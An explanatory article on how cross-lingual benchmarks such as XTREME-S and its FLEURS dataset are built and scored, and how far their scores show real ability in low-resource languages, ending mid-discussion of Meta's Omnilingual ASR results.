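# Do cross-lingual benchmarks such as XTREME-S measure real ability in low-resource languages?

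## What cross-lingual benchmarks test and what counts as a low-resource language

Cross-lingual benchmarks are standard tests of how well AI models work in many languages. Most are fixed collections of datasets for different tasks, called suites, with common rules for training and scoring so that researchers can compare models. Researchers usually train the models on a few languages with abundant data, such as English, Spanish and Mandarin, and use the suites to measure cross-lingual transfer, which is how much of that learning carries over to languages with little data. *XTREME-S* (Conneau, Bapna and colleagues, 2022) introduced such a suite for speech in 102 languages.

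A high benchmark score in Lao or Wolof may not show that a model has learned the language. The model may have relied on what it learned from a related language, or the test may cover only a small, easy part of what people do with the language. How much a score shows depends on which languages the benchmark includes, what training it allows, what it counts as a mistake, and how ability is defined.

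### Why most languages have little data

The world has more than 7,000 languages, but a few supply most of the text and speech that models learn from. The training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, included 119 languages but was about 93% English, as Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues note in *MEGA* (2023).

A language's number of speakers only partly explains how many models it has. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counts the models for each language on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the number of models (with both on a logarithmic scale). Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers and 10 models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million.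 When languages are ranked by number of models, the counts fall more steeply after roughly the 116th language. Nearly all the languages above that point are official languages of a state or an international body, with schools, offices and publishers that produce text in them. This pattern does not prove that official status leads to more models, and the number of models reflects the effort spent on a language rather than the quality of its models.

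*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, lists more direct causes of data scarcity. Many datasets come from Wikipedia, so languages with few articles, such as Kinyarwanda, are left out. In many Indigenous communities, people now use English or Spanish for chatting and technology and write little online in their own language. Where a language has no settled spelling, the same word appears in several forms, which leaves even less data for each form.

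The same review found no agreement on what "low-resource" means. Some papers mean a lack of data, others a lack of speakers, trained linguists, software or political standing. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, found that researchers have called 1,073 languages low-resource, and these have from a few hundred to over a billion speakers. The most workable definition is a language with little recorded speech, text or labelled data for training models, however many people speak it. A high-resource language has plenty of such data. Labelled data means examples with the right answer attached, such as a recording with its transcript. Unlabelled data is raw text or audio.

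Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) introduced the usual way to grade languages in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes based on how much labelled and unlabelled data each had. They measured labelled data by counting datasets in two large catalogues, and unlabelled data by counting Wikipedia pages.

| Class | Name | Data | Example | Languages | Speakers |
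|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | almost none of either kind | Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | some unlabelled, almost no labelled | Navajo | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | a small set of labelled datasets | Zulu | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | much unlabelled, too little labelled | Indonesian | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | much unlabelled, less labelled than class 5 | Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
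| 5 | The Winners | plenty of both | Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The ranking has held up, though the classes are coarse. Massoud and Ahmadi score 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 by their presence in text collections, models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and translated text. In pairs of languages from different classes, the one in the higher class had the higher score 96% of the time. But class explains only 61% of the variation in scores, and scores within class 0 alone range from 0 to 60. Some low scores also reflect how data is labelled. The code for Malay covers about 250 million speakers but scores only 24, because researchers label most of the data from that group of closely related varieties as Indonesian.

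Almost three-quarters of all languages score below 10, and only 210 appear in any of the nine benchmarks that Massoud and Ahmadi counted. The number of languages with some test is higher, since they left out benchmarks that cover a single language family. Even so, the great majority of languages have no benchmark score.

### Transfer, and the three ways to test it

Transfer starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict hidden parts of a very large amount of unlabelled text or audio in many languages. Because the model uses the same parameters for every language, words and sounds that behave alike in different languages tend to end up with similar internal representations. The model is then fine-tuned, which means it is trained further on a smaller labelled set for one task. If it represents a Swahili sentence much as it represents the matching English one, it may be able to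 perform a task in Swahili after learning it from English examples.

How much a model's ability carries over from one language to another depends partly on how closely the languages are related. A language family is a group of languages with a common ancestor, and close relatives within it share much of their vocabulary, grammar and sound. Galician, spoken by about two million people in north-west Spain, descends from Latin, as do Portuguese and Spanish. "Night" is *noite* in both Galician and Portuguese and *noche* in Spanish, so a model trained on plenty of Portuguese and Spanish data has a large advantage when it starts on Galician. Georgian has no close relatives with that much data. Its word for "night" is *ghame*, and the other languages in its family, Kartvelian, are small and have hardly any data. Hu, Ruder and colleagues (2020) wanted the *XTREME* suite to include at least two languages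 from each family where possible, but Georgian is its only Kartvelian language.

Researchers test transfer in three settings, and the same model can look quite different in each.

**Zero-shot** means that the model gets no labelled examples in the target language. In XTREME's inference task, a model trains on 392,702 English sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, and is then tested on 5,010 pairs in another language, such as Swahili. Despite the name, the model has usually read a good deal of Swahili during pre-training. Hu and colleagues picked their languages from the 100 largest Wikipedias so that there would be enough text for this. A zero-shot score therefore reflects both what the model transferred from English and what it learned from the target language itself. The set-up also favours English. Ruder, Constant and colleagues (2021), in *XTREME-R*, attribute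 part of the gap between English and other languages to the English-only fine-tuning, since models that train on labelled data in each language perform more evenly.

**Few-shot fine-tuning** gives the model a little labelled data in the target language. In XTREME-S, that means about ten hours of recorded sentences with transcripts for each of the 102 languages. *XTREME-UP* (Ruder, Clark and colleagues, 2023) instead limits the data to as many examples as a trained person can label in eight hours, which is closer to what a team working on a neglected language could manage. A few-shot score also reflects how quickly the model learns from a small sample, so it is not comparable with a zero-shot score.

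**Prompting** skips the training and puts the instructions, often with a few worked examples, directly into the input of a large language model. Ahuja and colleagues tested prompts with examples in the test language, prompts with examples in English, and prompts where the test item was machine-translated into English. On a task of choosing the right ending for a story, GPT-4 scored 77.6% in Burmese when it worked in Burmese and 93.2% when it got an English translation. With English examples, GPT-3.5 sometimes replied to questions in Quechua or Haitian Creole that it did not understand the language, which it almost never did when the examples were in that language. These scores are from 2023 models and are long out of date, but they are still hard to interpret because a system can do a Burmese task very well when the language model itself handles no Burmese. On the scarce-data tasks of XTREME-UP,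 Ruder and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning on a few hundred examples than by prompting.

### How the tests count mistakes

For speech recognition the standard measure is word error rate, or WER. A program lines up the model's transcript with the correct one and counts the words that the model substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I). It then divides by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

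WER = (S + D + I) / N

Character error rate, or CER, is calculated the same way as WER, but over characters instead of words. Suppose the speaker says "the boat left at noon" and the model writes "the boat left at moon". One word in five is wrong, so WER is 1/5, or 20%. The sentence has 21 characters, including spaces, and one is wrong, so CER is 1/21, or 4.8%.

The gap between WER and CER grows with word length. If a model gets 5% of characters wrong at random, it gets a four-letter word right with probability 0.95⁴, about 81%, and a twelve-letter word right with probability 0.95¹², about 54%. So a language such as Malayalam, which uses one word where English uses several, gets a much higher WER for the same share of wrong characters. Differences in spacing also raise WER more than CER. *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (K, Gopinath and colleagues, 2024) gives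 a five-word Māori sentence in which *rorohiko* may also be written *roro hiko*. The extra space counts as one substitution and one insertion, so WER is 40%, while CER is 4.2%.

WER becomes uninformative when a recogniser gets almost every word wrong. In *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026) trained a recogniser on less than eight hours of recordings of Uneme, an endangered language of Nigeria. Its WER was 99.7%, while its CER was 46.1%. On a second set of recordings, in which a speaker repeated phrases slowly word by word, WER reached 162%. Substitutions and deletions together cannot exceed the number of words in the correct transcript, so a WER of 162% means that the model inserted many words nobody said.

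CER also agrees somewhat better with human opinion. K and colleagues had 20 people per language rate machine transcripts in English, Malayalam and Arabic. Rankings by CER matched the human rankings slightly more closely in all three (a correlation of 0.51 against 0.47 in Malayalam). However, CER counts differences in script as errors, so the same Mandarin sentence in simplified and in traditional characters differs by 37.5%. Scores from two papers can be compared on either measure only if both papers treat capitals, punctuation and spaces identically, as *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) warns when it gives its own formulas.

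BLEU, the common score for translation, runs from 0 to 100 and rises with the number of short word sequences the output shares with a human reference translation.

### From XTREME to tests of agents

Before 2020, researchers tested multilingual models on scattered tasks, often in languages that resembled one another. XTREME tested models on nine text tasks across 40 languages under one set of rules, with zero-shot transfer from English as the main setting. By April 2021, the best average score had risen from 55.8 to 81.4. Most of the gain came from finding a sentence's translation in a large pool of sentences, where scores rose from 47.7 to 92.7. Scores on question answering and grammatical tagging had barely changed.

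In response, Ruder and colleagues created XTREME-R. They dropped two tasks that left little room for progress and covered few languages, and added three harder ones. They also added ten languages, including Wolof, Haitian Creole and Cusco Quechua, for a total of 50. Because a single average had hidden how uneven progress was, they supplied tools that break scores down by language and error type.

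XTREME-S moved the series to speech in 2022 and replaced zero-shot testing with fine-tuning on small labelled sets. XTREME-UP kept the small labelled sets but returned mostly to text. It evaluates models only on 88 under-represented languages, using everyday tasks such as autocomplete and reading text from scanned pages.

Most benchmark suites for large language models have no training stage. MEGA, for example, prompts models on 16 existing datasets covering 70 languages. Other suites test a single skill or focus on one region. Belebele tests reading comprehension in 122 languages, and IrokoBench covers 16 African languages. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) uses both Belebele and IrokoBench. ML-SUPERB, a speech benchmark, covers 143 languages.

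The newest suites test agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026) adapted 699 such tasks, including ordering food and planning trips, into 23 languages for *BabelArena*. All five frontier models they tested had a lower average success rate in the eight low-resource languages than in the seven high-resource ones. Some of that gap may come from translation quality, which averaged 3.91 out of 5 in the low-resource group and 4.28 in the high-resource group. Those two scores are not reliably comparable, because human experts rated the high-resource translations and a language model rated the rest.

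The suites also disagree on which languages are low-resource. XTREME-UP uses Joshi's classes 1 to 3, which include Estonian but not Hindi, and treats Hindi as high-resource. BabelArena puts Hindi in a middle group. Benchmarks also test some languages more thoroughly than others. In an audit of 51 benchmarks, *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) found that class 5 languages are tested on a median of 14 kinds of task, while the 160 languages in classes 0 to 2 are typically tested on one to three.

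### Three meanings of ability

Unless the test is faulty, a speech model's high score in Galician shows directly that the model can do the test task, which might be to transcribe sentences that volunteers read aloud from a script.

A speaker of Galician is more likely to care whether the model can do the task in ordinary use, such as transcribing a phone call or a voice message from someone who switches to Spanish halfway through. Hu and colleagues warned at the start of the series that a language can vary by task, subject and level of formality, so XTREME offers only "a glimpse" of how well a model generalises.

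Ability may also mean knowing what is specific to a language, such as the words, spellings and grammar that Galician does not share with Portuguese or Spanish. Some researchers include everyday knowledge shared by a language's speakers. Strong models can do poorly on this kind of knowledge even in languages with a large presence online. Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues (2025) report in *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* that the largest models were still mediocre at Polish grammar and vocabulary on a test of 600 hand-written questions.

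Any of these can occur without the others. GPT-4 did the Burmese story task without needing any Burmese because the stories were first run through a translator. The Uneme recogniser had learned something about the language but was useless for the task. It got almost every word wrong, yet its error rate was only 27% when Chen and colleagues scored it on the features that make up each sound, such as whether the lips are rounded.

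A suite can test two of the meanings of "real ability" separately. *Global PIQA* (2025) has one set of common-sense questions translated into 131 language varieties, for comparing languages on the same task. Native speakers of 136 varieties wrote the other set from scratch, often about local food and customs. Both sets are multiple choice, so neither covers ordinary use.

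## How XTREME-S is built and scored

XTREME-S tests a speech model on seven tasks that draw on five datasets. Researchers always fine-tune the model on some labelled speech in the target language, so the benchmark measures transfer only indirectly, by how well learning from other languages makes up for a small labelled set.

| Dataset | Task | Languages | Training speech | Material | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
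| FLEURS | recognition | 102 | 999 hours | translated sentences, read aloud | CER |
| MLS | recognition | 8 | 80 hours | audiobooks | WER |
| VoxPopuli | recognition | 14 | 1,300 hours | European Parliament speeches | WER |
| CoVoST-2 | translation into English | 21 | 566 hours | sentences read aloud | BLEU |
| FLEURS | language identification | 102 | 999 hours | as above | accuracy |
| MINDS-14 | intent classification | 14 varieties | 2 hours | banking requests | accuracy |
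| FLEURS | retrieval (optional) | 5 | 49 hours | as above | accuracy |

### FLEURS, the only dataset with all 102 languages

FLEURS is the only test for most languages in the suite. Conneau, Ma and colleagues (2022) built it from the 2,009 public sentences of FLoRes-101, a translation benchmark of 3,001 English Wikipedia sentences that human translators put into 101 languages. For each language, Conneau and colleagues had three native speakers read every sentence aloud, aiming for at least 30% of each sex. Other workers then checked that each recording matched its sentence.

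They threw out the recordings that failed this check. In the first version, about 21.5% of sentences had no valid recording, and the rest had between one and three. This left about 12 hours of speech per language, about 10 of them for training. The sentences cover topics such as politics, science, travel and sport. The languages come from 17 families and use 27 writing systems.

Of the 2,009 sentences, 1,509 are for training, 150 for development (choosing settings such as the learning rate) and 350 for testing. No speaker in the test set appears in the training set, so a model cannot score higher by learning particular voices. Every language has the same sentences, numbered the same way, so a model is trained and tested on the same content in Wolof as in Thai. This also means that nearly all the text is translated from English.

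### The other tasks

MLS (Multilingual LibriSpeech) contains audiobooks read by volunteers in Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. The full collection has about 50,000 hours, but XTREME-S allows only ten labelled hours per language. VoxPopuli contains speeches from the European Parliament in 14 languages, with labelled data ranging from 543 hours for English to 10 for Slovenian. Both datasets test speech recognition, and neither includes a language from outside Europe.

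CoVoST-2 tests translation from speech in 21 languages into written English. Its recordings come from Common Voice, a project in which volunteers read sentences aloud. Professional translators wrote the English versions. A language counts as "low-resource" here if CoVoST-2 has few labelled hours for it, so the group includes Arabic, Dutch and Japanese, which have plenty of text and speech elsewhere.

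The two classification tasks need no transcript. In language identification, the model takes a FLEURS recording and classifies it as one of 102 languages, so guessing would be right about 1% of the time. In MINDS-14, it takes a recording of a customer talking to a bank and picks one of 14 purposes for the call. MINDS-14 includes 14 language varieties but only 12 languages, because three of the varieties are kinds of English.

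The optional task is retrieval. The model is given a spoken sentence and must find its transcript among the FLEURS sentences plus 100,000 Wikipedia sentences in the same language. The task covers English, Amharic, Hindi, Japanese and Yoruba. The XTREME-S paper left the results for this task blank. The FLEURS paper has results for an easier version, in which the model searches only the FLEURS test sentences. The baseline found the right text 76.9% of the time on average, but only 4.7% of the time in the four East Asian languages. Conneau and colleagues suspect that the model split East Asian text into units differently in pre-training and fine-tuning.

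### What the designers wanted, and what they allowed

Conneau and colleagues wanted tasks that the best models of 2022 had not mastered and languages that covered many kinds of grammar and sound. They also wanted research groups to be able to train a model on each task within a few days on a few GPUs, which is one reason they fine-tuned one model on all of a dataset's languages at once.

Two aims for the XTREME-S data conflicted. The data was supposed to reflect the difficulties that people who build speech systems face, but it also had to be public and free to redistribute for research. BABEL, a collection of telephone conversations in 17 African and Asian languages, reflects those difficulties far better than audiobooks do. It is not among the seven tasks, possibly because the Linguistic Data Consortium distributes it under its own licence.

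XTREME-S lets researchers pre-train on any unlabelled speech, though Conneau and colleagues prefer that everyone use similar collections so that results are comparable. The only labelled speech researchers may use is what the recognition tasks supply, so a team that trains on tens of thousands of hours of transcribed English and then fine-tunes on the ten English hours of MLS does not have a valid entry. For translation, teams may add public collections of translated text if they list them. Teams may also use a separate language model to correct transcripts, but must then report the score without it too. Conneau and colleagues explain that they want to find methods that learn well from little data, and that more labelled data would predictably give better results.

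The test sets are public and include the answers. Conneau and colleagues trust researchers to choose all their settings on the development set and to use the test set only for the final result. In 2022 the main risk was that a team might tune its model to the test set by trying many versions. Developers now also train on huge mixed collections of data and may not know whether these contain the test sets.

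*Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) shows how this happens in models fine-tuned on fifty languages, 11 of which are also in FLEURS. For seven of the 11, the training corpus contained clips from FLEURS itself. The researchers recognised these clips because they matched FLEURS recordings of the same sentences in length to within 0.02 seconds. In Tajik, 181 of 200 FLEURS test clips contained a sentence that was also in the training clips, so a good FLEURS score after that training would partly reflect memory. The researchers therefore compared results only in Finnish, Gujarati, Lingala and Shona, whose training clips did not come from FLEURS. In those languages, the median model's improvement on FLEURS was 79% of its improvement on the researchers' own test clips.

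### The 2022 baselines

The XTREME-S paper compares two main models, each with 600 million parameters. w2v-BERT-51 was trained only on speech, while mSLAM was also trained on text in 101 languages and a small amount of transcribed speech. Both used about 429,000 hours of audio in 51 languages (Bapna, Cherry and colleagues, 2022, *mSLAM*). About 98% of it came from two European sources: 372,000 hours of European Parliament recordings from VoxPopuli and 50,000 hours of MLS audiobooks. The same sources supply two of the three speech recognition tests. The 17 African and Asian languages of BABEL contributed about 1,000 hours in total.

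Of the 20 Sub-Saharan languages in the suite, only Ganda, Swahili and Zulu had any speech in this mixture. These are the two models' average character error rates after fine-tuning on FLEURS:

| Region | Languages | Speech only (w2v-BERT-51) | Speech and text (mSLAM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 25 | 10.7 | 10.6 |
| Eastern Europe | 16 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Central Asia, Middle East, North Africa | 12 | 14.5 | 14.8 |
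| Sub-Saharan Africa | 20 | 15.6 | 16.4 |
| South Asia | 14 | 17.4 | 19.2 |
| South-East Asia | 11 | 14.7 | 14.9 |
| East Asia | 4 | 24.6 | 25.0 |
| All | 102 | 14.1 | 14.6 |

The XTREME-S paper's text and table disagree on some of these figures. The text gives average *word* error rates of 11.5 for Western Europe, 26.7 for Sub-Saharan Africa and 20.7 for South Asia, and cites the table above as the source. The FLEURS paper has nearly the same paragraph, but with the table's figures, and calls them character error rates, so the table is the better guide. In the table, South Asia has the worst results of the three regions, not Sub-Saharan Africa as in the text.

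The East Asian average also looks wrong. mSLAM's results are 39.8 for Cantonese, 23.1 for Mandarin, 39.2 for Japanese and 22.4 for Korean, which average 31.1, not the reported 25.0. For the speech-only model, weighting the seven regional figures by number of languages gives an overall average of 13.9, while the paper reports 14.1. An East Asian average of about 30 would account for the difference. The overall figures therefore seem sound, and the composite score below uses only those.

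South Asia's position depends on Urdu, where the speech-only model had a character error rate of 82.9%. Urdu and Hindi sound much alike in everyday speech, but Urdu uses a Perso-Arabic script and Hindi uses Devanagari. Conneau and colleagues found that the model wrote many Urdu sentences in Devanagari, so almost every character counted as wrong even where it recognized the words correctly. Without Urdu, the South Asian average falls from 17.4% to about 12.4%, which is better than the Sub-Saharan average.

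On CoVoST-2, the speech-only model had an average BLEU of 35.6 in the high-resource group (French, German, Spanish and Catalan) and 13.4 in the low-resource group of 12 languages. Scores varied widely within the low-resource group. Swedish had about two hours of training data and scored 33.9, slightly above German, which had well over a hundred hours. Tamil and Mongolian, with two or three hours each, scored 0.3, so the translations were useless. The mSLAM model scored about the same as the speech-only model, with averages of 35.5 and 13.7. A larger version of mSLAM with about two billion parameters raised the low-resource average to 15.6 but still scored 0.3 in Mongolian.

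### One score for everything

XTREME-S turns the six compulsory results into a single composite score, in which recognition and translation count for 40% each and classification for 20%:

Score = 0.4 × (100 − (FLEURS + MLS + VoxPopuli) / 3) + 0.4 × CoVoST-2 + 0.2 × (language identification + MINDS-14) / 2

The first bracket turns error rates into something like accuracy, so that higher is always better. The speech-only baseline had error rates of 14.1, 9.9 and 9.3 on the three recognition sets, a BLEU of 20.4, and classification accuracies of 71.4 and 82.7. The average error is 11.1, so recognition adds 0.4 × 88.9 = 35.56. Translation adds 0.4 × 20.4 = 8.16 and classification adds 0.1 × (71.4 + 82.7) = 15.41. The total is 59.13, which matches the published 59.1. The same calculation for mSLAM gives the published 59.7.

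| Part of the score | Maximum | Speech only | Speech and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 40 | 35.56 | 35.48 |
| Translation | 40 | 8.16 | 8.24 |
| Classification | 20 | 15.41 | 16.02 |
| Total | 100 | 59.13 | 59.74 |

The mSLAM model has the higher composite score, but it made more errors transcribing FLEURS, particularly in African and South Asian languages. Almost all of its 0.61-point lead comes from classification, including about 0.42 points from MINDS-14, the banking task, which has two hours of training speech and no African language.

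Translation has by far the most room to raise the total. The speech-only model is about 41 points short of 100, and translation accounts for almost 32 of them. Much of that translation gap cannot be closed because a sentence has many good translations, so even a careful human translator scores well below 100 BLEU against someone else's version.

The formula labels all three recognition results as word error rates, but the published totals can be reproduced only with the FLEURS character error rate. The scoring software released with XTREME-S returns both rates for FLEURS, and its documentation lists the 14.6 as a word error rate. The leaderboard code at Hugging Face, the company that hosts the suite, uses word error rate for FLEURS. Word error rates are usually much higher, as the last section showed. A Chinese sentence written without spaces, for example, counts as a single word, so one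 wrong character makes the whole sentence wrong. If the change of unit raised a model's FLEURS figure by only five points, its composite would drop by 0.67, which is more than the gap between the two baselines.

### How much each language counts

The formula's task weights imply a weight for each language. FLEURS recognition is a third of the 40% for recognition, or 13.33% of the score, and language identification is another 10%. If the 102 FLEURS languages count equally, each carries 0.131% through recognition and 0.098% through language identification. A language that appears only in FLEURS, such as Yoruba, therefore carries about 0.23% of the score.

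German appears in every scored dataset. It gets the same 0.23% weight from FLEURS as Yoruba, plus 1.67% from MLS (an eighth of that dataset's weight), 0.95% from VoxPopuli (a fourteenth), 1.90% from CoVoST-2 (a twenty-first) and 0.71% from MINDS-14 (a fourteenth). Its total weight is 5.47%, about 24 times that of Yoruba.

| Language | FLEURS, both tasks | MLS | VoxPopuli | CoVoST-2 | MINDS-14 | Total |
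|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.23% | 1.67% | 0.95% | 1.90% | 0.71% | 5.47% |
| Polish | 0.23% | 1.67% | 0.95% | none | 0.71% | 3.56% |
| Welsh | 0.23% | none | none | 1.90% | none | 2.13% |
| Slovak | 0.23% | none | 0.95% | none | none | 1.18% |
| Yoruba | 0.23% | none | none | none | none | 0.23% |

German, French, Spanish, Italian and Dutch have equal weight and together make up 27% of the score. The 41 languages that Conneau and colleagues group under Europe make up about 69%. That figure does not count English's role as the target language for every translation in CoVoST-2. The 20 Sub-Saharan languages together make up 4.6%, less than German alone.

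These weights have little to do with how many people speak each language. Welsh has fewer than a million speakers, but it counts for about nine times as much as Bengali, which has 260 million by the paper's estimate. This is because volunteers recorded enough Welsh sentences for CoVoST-2, while Bengali is only in FLEURS.

About two-thirds of the languages in XTREME-S depend on FLEURS alone, and together they account for about a sixth of the score. The exact number is uncertain. According to the text of the XTREME-S paper, 36 languages are in at least two datasets, which leaves 66 with about 15% of the score. But the paper's lists of languages for each scored dataset yield only 30, which leaves 72 with about 16.5%. The count of 36 may be left over from a plan that included BABEL, since the scoring software still has an option for it.

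Cutting the character error rate by ten points in all 20 Sub-Saharan languages, from an average of 15.6 to 5.6, would lower the FLEURS average by 10 × 20/102 = 1.96 points and raise the composite by 0.26. One extra BLEU point on CoVoST-2 raises it by 0.4. Removing every transcription error in the 20 languages would raise the composite by only 0.41. Identifying those languages perfectly would add about 0.80, roughly twice as much, since the speech-only model identified them correctly only 59.1% of the time.

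These weights assume that each language counts equally within its dataset. That holds for the 2022 baselines, whose published averages on MLS, VoxPopuli and CoVoST-2 are plain means of the per-language scores. The leaderboard code instead puts all the languages of a test set into one file and calculates a single score, so a language with more test material counts for more. That would probably shift even more weight to languages like French, which has many more recordings in CoVoST-2 than Tamil.

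### What people use now

Few researchers seem to use the composite. The Hugging Face leaderboard has been showing a runtime error instead of a ranking. Hugging Face's storage for entries holds no submitted systems and one results file of 137 bytes, enough for a header and a couple of rows. The version of XTREME-S in the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, contains only FLEURS. Researchers also have other broad tests of speech models. *Towards Robust Speech Representation Learning for Thousands of Languages* (2024), which introduced the speech model XEUS, uses ML-SUPERB as its main test and FLEURS as a supplement.

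FLEURS itself is widely used. OpenAI's Whisper paper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), listed FLEURS error rates by language within months of the dataset's release. Microsoft advertises its transcription models by their rank on FLEURS, and Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1.5* calls it "the standard multilingual benchmark". Researchers have also built new tests from its recordings and sentences. *Fleurs-SLU* (2025) asks models to identify the topic of a recording in 102 languages and to answer questions about spoken passages in 92. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) uses CS-FLEURS, in which speakers mix languages, and adds a version with background noise.

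The way people use FLEURS has changed, though. XTREME-S limits labelled data so that every model learns each language from about the same ten hours. OpenAI trained Whisper on hundreds of thousands of hours of transcribed audio from the internet, then tested it on FLEURS without fine-tuning. Companies that sell transcription rarely disclose their training data. Under the XTREME-S limit, a low error rate in Hausa was evidence that a model could learn the language from little data. For a commercial model, it shows only that the model can transcribe these Hausa sentences, perhaps because its developer had collected a lot of Hausa data.

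Reports now calculate "the FLEURS average" in different ways. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) reports an average word error rate of 5.2% over 60 languages. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) reports 3.85%, but over nine languages, seven of them Asian and the other two Spanish and Portuguese. *FireRedAudio* (2026) covers all 102 languages, using word error rate for most and character-based measures for languages such as Chinese, Thai and Lao, where spaces do not mark words. *BuzzASR* (2026) pools FLEURS with Common Voice, except in 25 languages that Common Voice does not cover. Two of these averages can differ by several points even if the models perform equally well in every language they both support.

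## Three answers to what a good score shows

Researchers disagree about what it shows when a model transcribes the Galician sentences in FLEURS with few mistakes. Some take the score as evidence that the model can transcribe Galician. Others think it mostly shows how close Galician is to Portuguese and Spanish. Still others think many benchmark scores depend little on the test language, because the items came from English and the model may get its answers from what it learned or memorised in English.

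Few researchers hold only one of these views. Conneau and colleagues, who built XTREME-S to measure transfer, also urge others to work on the gaps between regions. But the views lead to different predictions, so evidence can count for or against each.

### The score shows real ability

Conneau and colleagues want speakers of under-represented languages to have "an equal voice on the Internet", but most languages have too little recorded speech to train a model alone. Multilingual pre-training addresses this through "unsupervised cross-lingual transfer from higher-resource languages", after which a few hours of labelled speech are enough to build a recogniser. XTREME-S is therefore meant to measure transfer, and a good score shows that it worked. Conneau and colleagues also argue that their choice of languages gives "a good estimate of the generalization ability of multilingual models", so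 a method that works across the benchmark's 102 languages should work in others too.

Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues at Meta (2025) applied this approach on a much larger scale in *Omnilingual ASR*. They released a family of speech recognition models for more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no recogniser had covered before.

In pre-training, the model processed 4.3 million hours of unlabelled speech. Training hid short stretches of each recording, and the model had to pick the code for the hidden sound from a set that included 100 wrong ones. The largest version of this speech encoder has about 6.5 billion parameters, roughly eleven times as many as the 2022 baselines for XTREME-S. The team then trained it on transcribed speech in 1,690 languages. The paper reports a total of 120,710 hours, although its listed sources add up to about 177,700.

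Most of these languages have little transcribed speech, so the team sampled them more often than in proportion to their share of the data. Within each collection of recordings, a language with *n* of the collection's *N* hours supplied training examples in proportion to (*n*/*N*)^0.25. A language with 1,000 hours would therefore come up about 5.6 times as often as a language with one hour, rather than 1,000 times as often. In a trial with a smaller model, this weighting and a similar adjustment between collections cut the average character error rate from 26.4% to 23.1% in languages with less than ten hours, without raising it in high-resource languages.

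The model can also take a code for the language and script it should write in. This helps prevent mistakes like those of the 2022 baseline, which often wrote Urdu in the Hindi script.

These are the results for the largest model, with languages grouped by how much transcribed speech they had in training:

| Transcribed speech | Languages | Average character error rate | Languages under 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
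| More than 50 hours | 249 | 3.1% | 236 (95%) |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | under 5% | 841 (95%) |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 18.0% | 195 (36%) |

The middle row is the best evidence that a modest amount of data is enough, but the rows probably also differ in the kind of speech they contain. Many languages get most of their data from MMS-lab, a collection of clean recordings, mainly of religious texts, with only a handful of readers per language. The newer collections contain more spontaneous speech and average about ten hours per language, so many of their languages probably fall in the bottom row. Harder recordings may therefore explain some of the gap between 18.0% and under 5%.

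A character error rate of 10% is also a loose standard, since it can leave a mistake in nearly half of all six-letter words.

To test what a few hours of speech could achieve in a single language, Keren and colleagues then fine-tuned smaller models separately on 11 languages, each with between five and ten hours of training speech. The table compares the best of six such models with the largest multilingual model, which had no special training for any of these languages.

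| Language | Hours | Multilingual model | Best single-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puno Quechua (Peru) | 9.9 | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Upper Sorbian (Germany) | 9.1 | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| Asturian (Spain) | 8.1 | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| Central Kurdish (Iraq, Iran) | 9.1 | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| Dhivehi (Maldives) | 7.6 | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| Võro (Estonia) | 9.5 | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Luxembourgish (Luxembourg) | 8.5 | 6.1% | 7.1% |
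| Aja (Benin) | 9.5 | 7.5% | 7.9% |
| Nigerian Fulfulde (Nigeria) | 6.5 | 26.8% | 14.4% |
| Igo (Togo) | 7.2 | 24.3% | 15.3% |
| Eloyi (Nigeria) | 7.6 | 38.9% | 29.1% |

Five of the 11 languages had error rates below 5% with a model of their own. The approach did worst in Eloyi, Igo and Nigerian Fulfulde, though extra training also helped most in those languages. *BuzzASR* reports similar results on a larger scale. It fine-tuned OpenAI's Whisper separately for each of the 102 FLEURS languages, many with only about ten hours of speech, and cut the median character error rate from 15.5% to 7.6%.

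The Meta team also tried to do without fine-tuning. They trained a version of the model on groups of recordings from one language, each with its transcript except the last, which the model had to transcribe. This taught it to use examples in its input. They then tested it on 32 languages whose transcripts it had never seen. Without examples, the best model had an average character error rate of 26.3%. The rate was 17.6% with five examples and 14.4% with ten. Keren and colleagues call this zero-shot, although the model does get labelled examples. Much of the improvement seems to be in spelling. For the German *was kommt als nächstes* ("what comes next"), a model without examples wrote *vas komt als nekstes*, which is roughly how it sounds, while the model with examples wrote *was komt als nächstes*. But German has close relatives in the training data, and half of the 32 languages were also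 high-resource. The average error rate would probably be higher for 32 languages like Eloyi.

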